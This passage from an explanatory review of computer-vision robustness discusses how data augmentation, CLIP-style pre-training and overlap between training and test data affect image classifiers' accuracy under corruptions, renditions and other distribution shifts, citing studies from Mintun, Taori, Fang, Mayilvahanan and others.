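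Training on all the other corruptions worked much better here than it had for Geirhos and colleagues. It improved accuracy on 12 of the 13 corruptions that Yin and colleagues could test this way, probably partly because many corruptions in CIFAR-10-C resemble each other. For example, a network that hasn't trained on shot noise has still trained on speckle noise, which looks almost the same. No other corruption closely resembles fog, and accuracy on it rose by less than a point. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 54.3% to 90.2% with only shot and speckle noise in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast of their images to 30% before adding noise, which probably made the task harder, and they used larger images and a different network.

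### Similarity between the alteration and the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this kind of resemblance directly. They took a network with standard training and recorded how an alteration $t$ changes the activity in its last hidden layer, averaged over 100 images. Call the result $f(t)$. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

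$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations that the method can produce and the second term is the average effect of the corruption. The minimum means that a method counts as close if even one of its alterations in the sample comes near the corruption. Mintun and colleagues chose it because of a small experiment in which they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it, so a network seems to need only a few relevant examples.

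They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (1 means the two orderings match perfectly). Some of the operations visibly resemble corruptions. Solarizing an image, which inverts its bright pixels, puts bright spots where impulse noise might, and overlaying several shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur. AugMix overlays shifted copies, so it gives a network some practice with blur even though its list of operations doesn't include blur. Careful researchers removed the test corruptions from the training recipe, but this does not make the test entirely new to the network.

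In 2019, AugMix more than halved the error on CIFAR-10-C, and on the 100-class version it reduced the average error of four network designs from 55.6% to 38.3%. In 2020, DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C by 23 points. To find out how much these well-known gains depended on the particular corruptions, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new ones, such as sparkles, ripples and checkerboards, and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strengths so that a network with standard training would have about the same error on the new set, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), as on the old one.

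| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
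| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of each training image, lost nearly all of its advantage on the new corruptions. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), which introduced it, had already reported that the method's gains were concentrated in noise corruptions. The broader methods kept more of their advantage, with AugMix and DeepAugment each retaining a little under 60%. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation. These models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from the old set to the new one, so the new corruptions were not simply harder for robust models in general.

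Even within the new set, the gains were very uneven. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about 2 points on inverse sparkles. Every method did much better than standard training on blue sample noise, which is conceptually similar to impulse noise although the distance measure placed it far away. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian score 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard training. The distance measure is evidently imperfect, and its misplacement of blue sample noise made augmentation look better than it was.

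The similarity account may also help explain why closeness to the original image, which Yoo and Yoon measured, poorly predicted the size of the gains. A method can be close to the original image but far from the test corruption, or the reverse. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many dissimilar operations to a recipe does little harm as long as one operation resembles the test corruption. A broad recipe is therefore a reasonable choice when the test corruption is unknown, since each added operation might resemble it.

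### New photographs and changes of style

Corruptions are useful for testing mostly because they are easy to produce. Taori and colleagues asked whether models that are robust to corruptions also tend to be robust to natural shifts. Of their 204 models, 86 used a method intended to increase robustness, such as special augmentation or adversarial training. They measured each model's effective robustness on image corruptions and on the new photographs of ImageNetV2. People are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original test.

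Among the models without standard training, the correlation between the two measures was 0.24, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial robustness, the correlation was −0.05. No single corruption was a consistent predictor across the natural shifts either. Robustness to blur or brightness changes correlated better with performance on new datasets, but models trained on those alterations had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. The correlations may be low partly because so few models had any effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which left little variation to predict. However, this lack of effective robustness is not reassuring about augmentation. The main exceptions were some of the models trained on far more data, which the next section covers.

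Taori and colleagues also tested models on neighboring video frames, which look nearly identical to people but which networks often label differently. On one set of videos, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so ordinary networks still got more of the difficult frames right.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed with the general conclusion, citing results on ImageNet-R, their set of paintings, toys and other renditions. Training with speckle noise reduced a ResNet-50's error on it only from 63.9% to 62.1%, but AugMix reduced it to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8% and the two together to 53.2%, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that performance on synthetic blur tracked performance on real blur. They cite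 an analysis which found that the way ImageNetV2's images were selected biased the comparison, and that correcting for this reduced the drop in accuracy from 11–14% to 3.6%.

The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues accept that augmentation works on ImageNet-R, where they calculate an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues found a natural shift on which augmentation did almost nothing. They trained models to recognize 20 types of business from 200,000 photographs of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. On storefronts in France, error rates roughly doubled whichever augmentation they used. A change of year or an older camera had much less effect, perhaps because French buildings and shop signs look noticeably different, while the other changes weren't obvious in the pictures.

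Mintun and colleagues suggest that the similarity between an augmentation and a shift could reconcile the two sets of results. They did not test this on natural shifts, but it fits what we know. Renditions differ from photographs mainly in texture and other local detail, which DeepAugment, AugMix and style transfer also change. Real blur resembles synthetic blur. But no standard augmentation reproduces the differences between American and French pharmacies, and nobody knows how to reproduce whatever separates ImageNetV2 from ImageNet. If this is right, whether augmentation helps with a natural shift depends on the shift and the augmentation. Augmentation helped most on renditions, but even there the best ResNet-50 mislabeled more than half of the images.

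### Camera views in robot control

The tests above are several years old, and Li and colleagues (2025) found that recent models' scores on several of them are saturating, so these tests are less informative about current systems. More recent evidence comes from robotics. In *REKI*, Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues (2026) describe a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot arm's movements. They adapted it to 40 simulated tabletop tasks, then tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes those tasks in seven ways over 10,030 attempts.

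The model's training included two forms of augmentation. The first randomly changed brightness, contrast and color saturation by up to 20% and cropped the images slightly. The second, camera dropout, sometimes removed one of the camera images. Marrie and colleagues retrained the model without each of these in turn, and once with an additional augmentation that mirrored the whole scene along with the robot's movements.

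| What changes in the test | Full recipe | Without color changes and cropping | Without camera dropout | With mirroring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 93.2% | 69.6% | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| Robot's starting state | 75.6% | 74.8% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 88.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% | 88.7% |
| Lighting | 97.7% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Background | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
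| Sensor noise | 98.6% | 96.6% | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| Object layout | 84.7% | 80.1% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

Removing either augmentation lowered the success rate under changed camera viewpoints by more than 20 points and made little difference to most other changes. Augmentation again protected against only some changes, but their similarity to the augmentations would not have fully predicted which ones. Changing the colors of the training images should help most with lighting, but it made no measurable difference there, probably because the model already succeeded almost every time. The large benefit for camera viewpoint is harder to explain, because the crops kept at least 95% of the image and the experiment did not separate cropping from the color changes.

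Camera dropout seems to work differently from the augmentations discussed so far. The viewpoint test moves only the external camera, not the one on the robot's wrist. A model that has had some training on the wrist camera alone can still act when the external view is unfamiliar. If this is why dropout helps, the model hasn't become invariant to viewpoint, and the protection would presumably disappear if both cameras moved.

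Mirroring raised the average success rate on a separate set of kitchen tasks from 33.5% to 38.4%, but lowered it by 6.5 points on LIBERO-Plus under changed viewpoints. Marrie and colleagues suggest that the model partly infers from the images whether the scene is mirrored, and that an unusual camera angle disrupts this inference.

Other training settings also affected viewpoint robustness. Adapting the pre-trained vision-language part of the model more slowly reduced success under changed viewpoints to 81.3%. A version that skipped pre-training on robot data, but trained longer on the tabletop tasks, scored 94.4% under changed viewpoints, slightly better than the full model. Pre-training on robot data mattered much more when the robot started from an unfamiliar position, raising success from 63.9% to 75.6%.

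## How does large-scale pre-training make a model robust, and by how much?

Pre-training has produced much larger gains on natural shifts than augmentation has. In 2021, CLIP recognized 60.2% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, while a network with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs recognized 25.2%. The gain comes mainly from the images in the pre-training data, and it varies a lot between shifts. Pre-training seems to do little about biases in the fine-tuning data.

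### What pre-training changes

Augmentation requires choosing how to alter each image, and nobody knows how to turn an American storefront into a French one. Pre-training avoids this problem by using data that already vary. A large collection of web images probably includes golden retrievers at night, from behind and drawn in pencil, so it exposes a model to conditions that a carefully assembled set of photographs lacks.

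Pre-training also changes where learning starts. A network trained from scratch on a few thousand veterinary photographs must learn all its features from them, including any accidental ones, such as the color of the clinic's floor. A pre-trained network already has features that were useful across many kinds of images, and fine-tuning can largely reuse them. Like augmentation, pre-training favors features that stay useful as the images vary, but the variation comes from differences among real images rather than from artificial changes to them.

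### How CLIP works

CLIP learns by matching images to captions. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's short account of the model, the task is to pick out an image's real caption from 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of $N$ images with their captions.
2. The image network turns each image into a list of numbers, $u_i$, and the text network turns each caption into another list of the same length, $v_i$. Both are scaled to length 1.
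3. Compute the similarity $u_i \cdot v_j$ of every image to every caption. It is 1 if the two lists are identical and lower the more they differ.
4. Adjust both networks so that real pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs less so.

The loss for this is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

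The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Suppose a batch has three captions, and their similarities to the retriever image, divided by $\tau$, are 5 for the right caption and 3 and 1 for the other two. The right caption then gets a probability of 87%, and training pushes it higher. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because it contrasts matched pairs with mismatched ones.

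In zero-shot use, the text network processes each class's caption once, producing a list of numbers that the model compares with the image network's output for the picture. These lists do the same job as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, but they come from class names instead of labeled examples, so changing the task only requires new names.

### Accuracy on shifted images

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

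| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Since the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, the differences are roughly CLIP's effective robustness. These differences are far outside the usual range. Even the exceptions that Taori and colleagues found in 2020 among models with more training data gained only a point or two. Across seven natural distribution shifts, CLIP models reduced the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

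Some of the differences overstate the change. A ResNet-101 was bound to do badly on ImageNet-A because of how the test's images were selected. CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, which makes the task easier. CLIP can also use a test's own class names, whereas an ImageNet model has to combine its outputs for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver to recognize a "person" in one set of videos. Switching CLIP to each test's own names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly because of large gains on the two video datasets.

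Radford and colleagues suggest that a zero-shot model is more robust because it can't learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet. When they trained a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points and average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, a drop discussed in a later section. But CLIP also differed from earlier models in its data, its loss and its use of language, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made it robust.

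### Which ingredient is responsible?

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used for classification and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had already made the number of images an unlikely cause. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy, but the models stay on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, so their effective robustness doesn't change.

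To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images that had both captions and ordinary labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They then trained the same image network on these images in two ways, with CLIP's method and as an ordinary classifier. At a given accuracy, the two models were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting CLIP's method with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, made the resulting model more accurate but no more robust for its accuracy.

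In a second experiment, the team kept the varied web images but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They took a network pre-trained on the images alone and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had similar effective robustness.

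The other candidates did not explain the robustness either. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Varying the classification captions in over a hundred ways changed effective robustness, but only as much as making the model worse by mixing random guesses into its predictions would.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the training distribution and that language helps indirectly, because captions let researchers train on varied images that nobody has labeled. The evidence is fairly strong, since both experiments hold the images fixed. The main weakness is scale. Their best model trained on the recovered captions alone reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, and they would have missed an effect of language that appears only in much larger models.

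The diversity of the training data is only part of the explanation, because the best source of data depends on the shift. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six sources of captioned images and found that none was best on every shift. Images from the stock-photo company Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while RedCaps, a collection of pictures posted on Reddit, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. This would make sense if a source helps most with test images that resemble its own. Shutterstock sells illustrations as well as photographs, and Reddit users often photograph things at home, as ObjectNet's workers did. On ImageNetV2, the models trained on all six sources fell on the same line.

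When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on images from two sources, its effective robustness was between those of models trained on either source alone. They used 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of images from across the web, and compared the result with models trained on 15 million images from one source. Using all 30 million images gave the same result, and changing the proportions shifted effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. In the experiment on corruptions by Mintun and colleagues, by contrast, a few relevant examples were enough to improve robustness. In pre-training, irrelevant images seem to dilute the effect of relevant ones. Nguyen and colleagues mostly used small training sets, so dilution may matter less for a model trained on billions of images.

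Larger training runs still make models more accurate on shifted images, and the choice of data affects how quickly accuracy improves. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (2023) fits power laws to the error rates of OpenAI's CLIP models and of open reproductions. With ten times as much training computation, the fitted error on five shifted sets falls by about 26% in one family of models and 42% in the other, compared with 22% and 31% on ImageNet.

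CLIP also fails on some images that people find easy. OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test, compared with 99.75% for people. It attributed this to CLIP generalizing poorly to images that its pre-training data did not cover. The next section discusses whether CLIP's successes on drawings are generalization at all, or come from having seen many drawings.

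### Robustness after fine-tuning

Many engineers use pre-training only as a starting point for fine-tuning, and the choice of pre-training data seems to matter less there. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks to recognize 182 animal species in iWildCam, a set of about 130,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They tested the networks on new photographs from the same cameras and on photographs from other cameras, with different backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet were much more robust to the change of camera than networks trained from scratch.

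The team then varied the pre-training data. Pre-training on 25,000 images, about a fifth as many as in the fine-tuning set, clearly improved effective robustness, but 5,000 gave almost no gain. The content of the images made little difference. Pre-training on ImageNet's 600 classes of objects was as useful as pre-training on its 400 classes of animals, even though the task involved only animals. For a fixed number of images, having more classes worked as well as having more images per class. Merging the 1,000 labels into 232 broader ones reduced robustness only slightly. Even pre-training on fractals helped somewhat, though much less than pre-training on photographs.

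On this task, fine-tuned CLIP models, including those pre-trained on 400 million images, had no more effective robustness than networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million. Ramanujan and colleagues call this result preliminary. If it holds, the benefit of more pre-training data on this task levels off below CLIP's scale.

This appears to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that the kind of images mattered and their number did not, but the experiments measure different things. A zero-shot model has to recognize a sketch using only what it learned in pre-training, so having sketches in the pre-training data helps a great deal. In the wildlife experiment, every network learned the task by fine-tuning on the same photographs, so pre-training probably contributed general features, which a network can learn from many kinds of images. The finding by Ramanujan and colleagues may also be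 specific to iWildCam. They note that on some other datasets, such as one of satellite images, pre-training and training from scratch gave the same line.

### Objects in unusual poses

Web photographs rarely show a bus upside down, so unusual poses are a good test of whether pre-training helps with conditions that are rare even in very large datasets. *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2023) tested 38 networks on 27,540 images, rendered from 17 detailed 3D models of objects at many angles. It used only objects that a ResNet-50 recognized over 90% of the time when upright. Rotation lowered accuracy by 29.5 points on average, and most at 90 degrees.

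The most robust network, a large Noisy Student pre-trained on 300 million images and fine-tuned on ImageNet, lost 14.5 points. Networks trained on larger datasets generally did better, but data alone were not enough. A smaller Noisy Student, trained on the same images but with about a seventh as many parameters, did no better than many networks trained on far less data. The CLIP models, which had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, also did not show the usual benefit of a large dataset.

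Abbas and Deny report that the choice of augmentation made little difference overall. However, Noisy Student, which was trained with heavy augmentation that included rotated and sheared images, beat SWAG, a group of networks pre-trained on 3.6 billion images with only cropping and flipping. The models differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation. Noisy Student was very robust when the whole picture was rotated, as in its training, and less so when only the object turned, which can expose parts that rotating a flat photograph can't, such as the underside of a bus.

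Combining changes made the problem worse. When the objects were both rotated around three axes and resized, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy under rotation alone by the accuracy under resizing alone predicted the accuracy under both. By this rule, a network that is right 90% of the time under each of five such changes would be right only 59% of the time under all five together.

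On real videos of household objects, the average drop relative to ImageNetV2 was only 5.2 points, and four networks with very large training sets, two of them CLIP models, did nearly as well on the videos as on ImageNetV2. Abbas and Deny suggest that the people filming did not capture all the unusual angles that a computer can render. The 29.5-point figure therefore applies to more extreme views than a camera usually records.

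People recognize objects from these views much better, at least if they have time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested five networks, chosen for their strong results on unusual poses, with 51 objects. The networks' accuracy fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited viewing time scored 98.0% and 98.9%. These networks are now several years old, so the gap may be different for current VLMs.

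### Extrapolation and dataset bias

These results don't explain why pre-training helps fine-tuned models on some shifts and not on others. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tested 55 pre-trained models after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. Some had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none exceeded 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

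One proposal is that pre-training helps a model extrapolate to conditions missing from the fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases in those data. The proposal's example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs. If all its fine-tuning photographs were taken by day, it has to extrapolate to work at night. If instead 90% of the cats were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, a model could score 90% by looking only at the setting, but would score 10% if the pattern were reversed. That failure would come from bias in the fine-tuning data rather than from missing conditions, since the model has already seen some outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

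A linear classifier shows why the two cases might differ. It adds up weighted features and answers "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs. If a feature is zero in every training image, its weight never moves. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this:

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\mathrm{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\mathrm{init}}$$

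Here $\hat{w}$ denotes the final weights and $w_{\mathrm{init}}$ the initial weights. The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the initial weights along directions in which those data do not vary, and fine-tuning does not change it.

Suppose the features are the shape of the muzzle and the orange glow of streetlights, which is zero in every daytime photograph. Fine-tuning on daytime photographs gives the muzzle a weight of 2, so a cat with a muzzle value of −1 has a total of −2 by day, and the model answers "cat". If the weight on the glow started at a random value of 3, it is still 3 after fine-tuning. At night, with a glow of 1, the total becomes −2 + 3 = 1 and the answer changes to "dog". Pre-training on images that include night scenes could have left that weight near zero, and the model would still answer "cat". But the indoor or outdoor setting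 does vary in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning determines its weight, whatever value pre-training gave it.

The proof requires a linear model, trained until the loss reaches its minimum, on data that it can't classify perfectly. Fine-tuned neural networks usually meet none of these conditions, so the claim depends on experiments. In the most controlled experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. Two changes added nothing new at test time: a color tint that went with certain labels only in training, and a change in how common each class was. The other two introduced unfamiliar tints or upside-down images. Two pre-trained models, each fine-tuned in three ways, had almost no effective robustness to the first two changes but significant effective robustness to the other two.

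They then trained a classifier to distinguish images in natural test sets from ImageNet's, and used it to split each test set into images that looked like ImageNet and images that didn't. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pre-training helped much more with the images that didn't. On ImageNetV2 it helped with neither group, perhaps because those images are harder rather than unfamiliar. The rule therefore seems more useful for identifying shifts where pre-training won't help than for guaranteeing that it will help on the rest.

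In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model trained to recognize blond hair can rely on gender instead. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the full dataset was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch, as measured by each model's performance on its worst group. The researchers then built a set of just 64 images, pairing photographs of women with copies edited to change only the hair color. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on these images gave high accuracy and much better robustness, even though none of them showed men. Training from scratch needed many more such images to reach similar accuracy. Pre-training apparently let the model extend what it learned to men, but only once gender no longer predicted hair color in the fine-tuning data.

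All these tests come from the group that proposed the rule, and the rule may be too strict. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work on language models in which pre-training did reduce reliance on misleading patterns, because the models learned more from the few training examples that broke the pattern. They regard this as another form of extrapolation, which is reasonable but makes the rule's boundary less clear, since the indoor dogs in their example are also a minority that breaks the pattern. Zero-shot use doesn't remove the problem either, because, as Radford and colleagues caution, a model can still rely on a misleading pattern if it appears in both the pre-training data and the test data.

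The 2026 robot-control experiment in the previous section also fits the weaker reading, that pre-training helps only when conditions are unfamiliar, and not always then. Pre-training on robot data helped with unfamiliar starting positions but apparently not with unfamiliar camera views.

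## Do pre-trained models generalize, or have they already seen the test conditions?

Pre-trained models do some of each. CLIP recognizes fewer than half as many drawings and paintings when trained only on photographs, so much of its success on such images depends on having seen similar ones. But most of the benefit comes from seeing drawings of other objects, so CLIP can generalize to some extent. The best models also match or beat people on images with artificial distortions that are probably rare on the web, although they may do so partly by using the background.

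### What web data contain

Renditions are out-of-distribution for networks trained on ImageNet, but web data contain plenty of them. LAION-400M is an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images that researchers use to reproduce CLIP. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found images similar to those in the benchmark. If a model has trained on sketches of golden retrievers, its accuracy on more such sketches is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar images.

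Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. That is far too few to explain CLIP's 35-point lead on sketches. But images can be similar without being duplicates. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no close match in the training data, and up to 69% of those with near-identical matches. This correlation doesn't show that the matches caused the higher accuracy, because sketches with many close matches may be more typical and easier to recognize.

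### Removing the most similar images

The direct test is to remove the similar images and train again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed just enough to make each test as unfamiliar to CLIP as it is to an ImageNet network:

1. Use an existing CLIP model to turn every image into a list of numbers. The similarity $s(a,b)$ of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point the same way.
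2. For each test image $t$, find the similarity of its closest match in ImageNet's training set, $s_t = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x)$. The collection of these values is the "similarity gap" between ImageNet and the test.
3. Remove every LAION image $x$ for which $s(t,x) > s_t$ for any test image $t$.

Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch of a retriever has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The procedure then removes all LAION images whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6, probably including many other sketches of retrievers. A sketch of a cat with a similarity of 0.5 stays, unless it is too close to some other test image.

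The experiment started with 200 million LAION images, left after removing redundant ones, plus ImageNet's training set. Another 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, were then removed so that no image in ImageNet-Sketch had a closer match in the remaining data than in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would score about 14% on the sketches, so most of CLIP's advantage remained. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered CLIP's accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

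LAION has few images that are closer to ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet than ImageNet's training images are, so close matches are not a good explanation for CLIP's results on these tests. Removing those images (fewer than 300,000 for each test) hardly changed accuracy.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images is one cause of CLIP's performance but not the main one. Similar images were still much more useful than dissimilar ones, since training on the 100 million images most similar to six ImageNet tests worked about as well as training on all 200 million. The team also acknowledged that their experiment had a gap, because removing sketches of dogs had left sketches of other animals and objects in the training data.

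### Training on photographs alone

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, addressed this gap by removing renditions altogether. The researchers labeled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting images that preserved fine texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the remaining images. At least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 experiment pruned for all six tests were renditions, or more than 11 million images. The corresponding figure for ImageNet's training set was 0.4%.

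The classifiers produced a set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. The team trained CLIP models from scratch on four datasets of 57 million images each. They also cleaned the test sets, because in several of them at least 5% of the images were of the wrong type. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of which use natural images and seven of which use renditions.

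| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalization. On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate as models trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. This ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images would probably not close the gap. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point.

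For renditions, the evidence is strong because every case used the same amount of data. If anything, the experiment understates the effect. The natural-image classifier was 98% precise on validation data, so around a million images in the "natural" set may not have been natural images.

The conclusion doesn't extend to every shift. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, CLIP trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data. This robustness might come from unusual photographs in the training data, such as chairs lying on their sides, but the experiment did not separate those from ordinary ones. Natural images also helped somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests.

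### Sketches of other objects

The 2023 pruning lowered accuracy on sketches by about five points, whereas removing all renditions cut accuracy on them by more than half. The results are compatible if a model needs to see some sketches, but not necessarily sketches of the objects in the test. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images and measuring their accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of objects.

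| Training images, in addition to photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that are not possible answers in the test | 36.9% |
| The same four kinds, plus sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

The model could therefore achieve about 70% of the total gain (17.4 of 24.8 points) without seeing any sketches of the tested objects. This is called compositional generalization. The model learns what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from sketches of other things, then combines the two. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this is why the 2023 pruning hurt performance so little, but say that further analysis is needed to rule out other causes. Their training sets had at most about 10 million images, far fewer than LAION.

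Compositional generalization can also fail. When the training data included sketches of some of the test's possible answers, accuracy on sketches of the other objects was 28.1%, lower than with no sketches in training (30.1%). The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the objects it has seen sketched. Generalization to quick doodles was even worse, with one model recognizing 50.7% of doodles of objects it had seen as doodles but only 1.7% of the rest. Its internal features for doodles overlapped less with those for other images, so what it had learned about the objects from photographs helped little.

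### Is ImageNet-C solved?

Li and colleagues make the same objection to ImageNet-C, because blur and compression are common on the web. On a simplified version with 16 broad categories, strong models' accuracy levels off, so the test no longer distinguishes them well.

Models still have room to improve on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 (lower is better) for its model, which learned from images without captions. Two leading models trained with captions, PEcore and SigLIP 2, scored 22.7 and 30.0. All three models scored within 1.1 points of each other on ImageNet-R, so that test seems closer to saturation than ImageNet-C.

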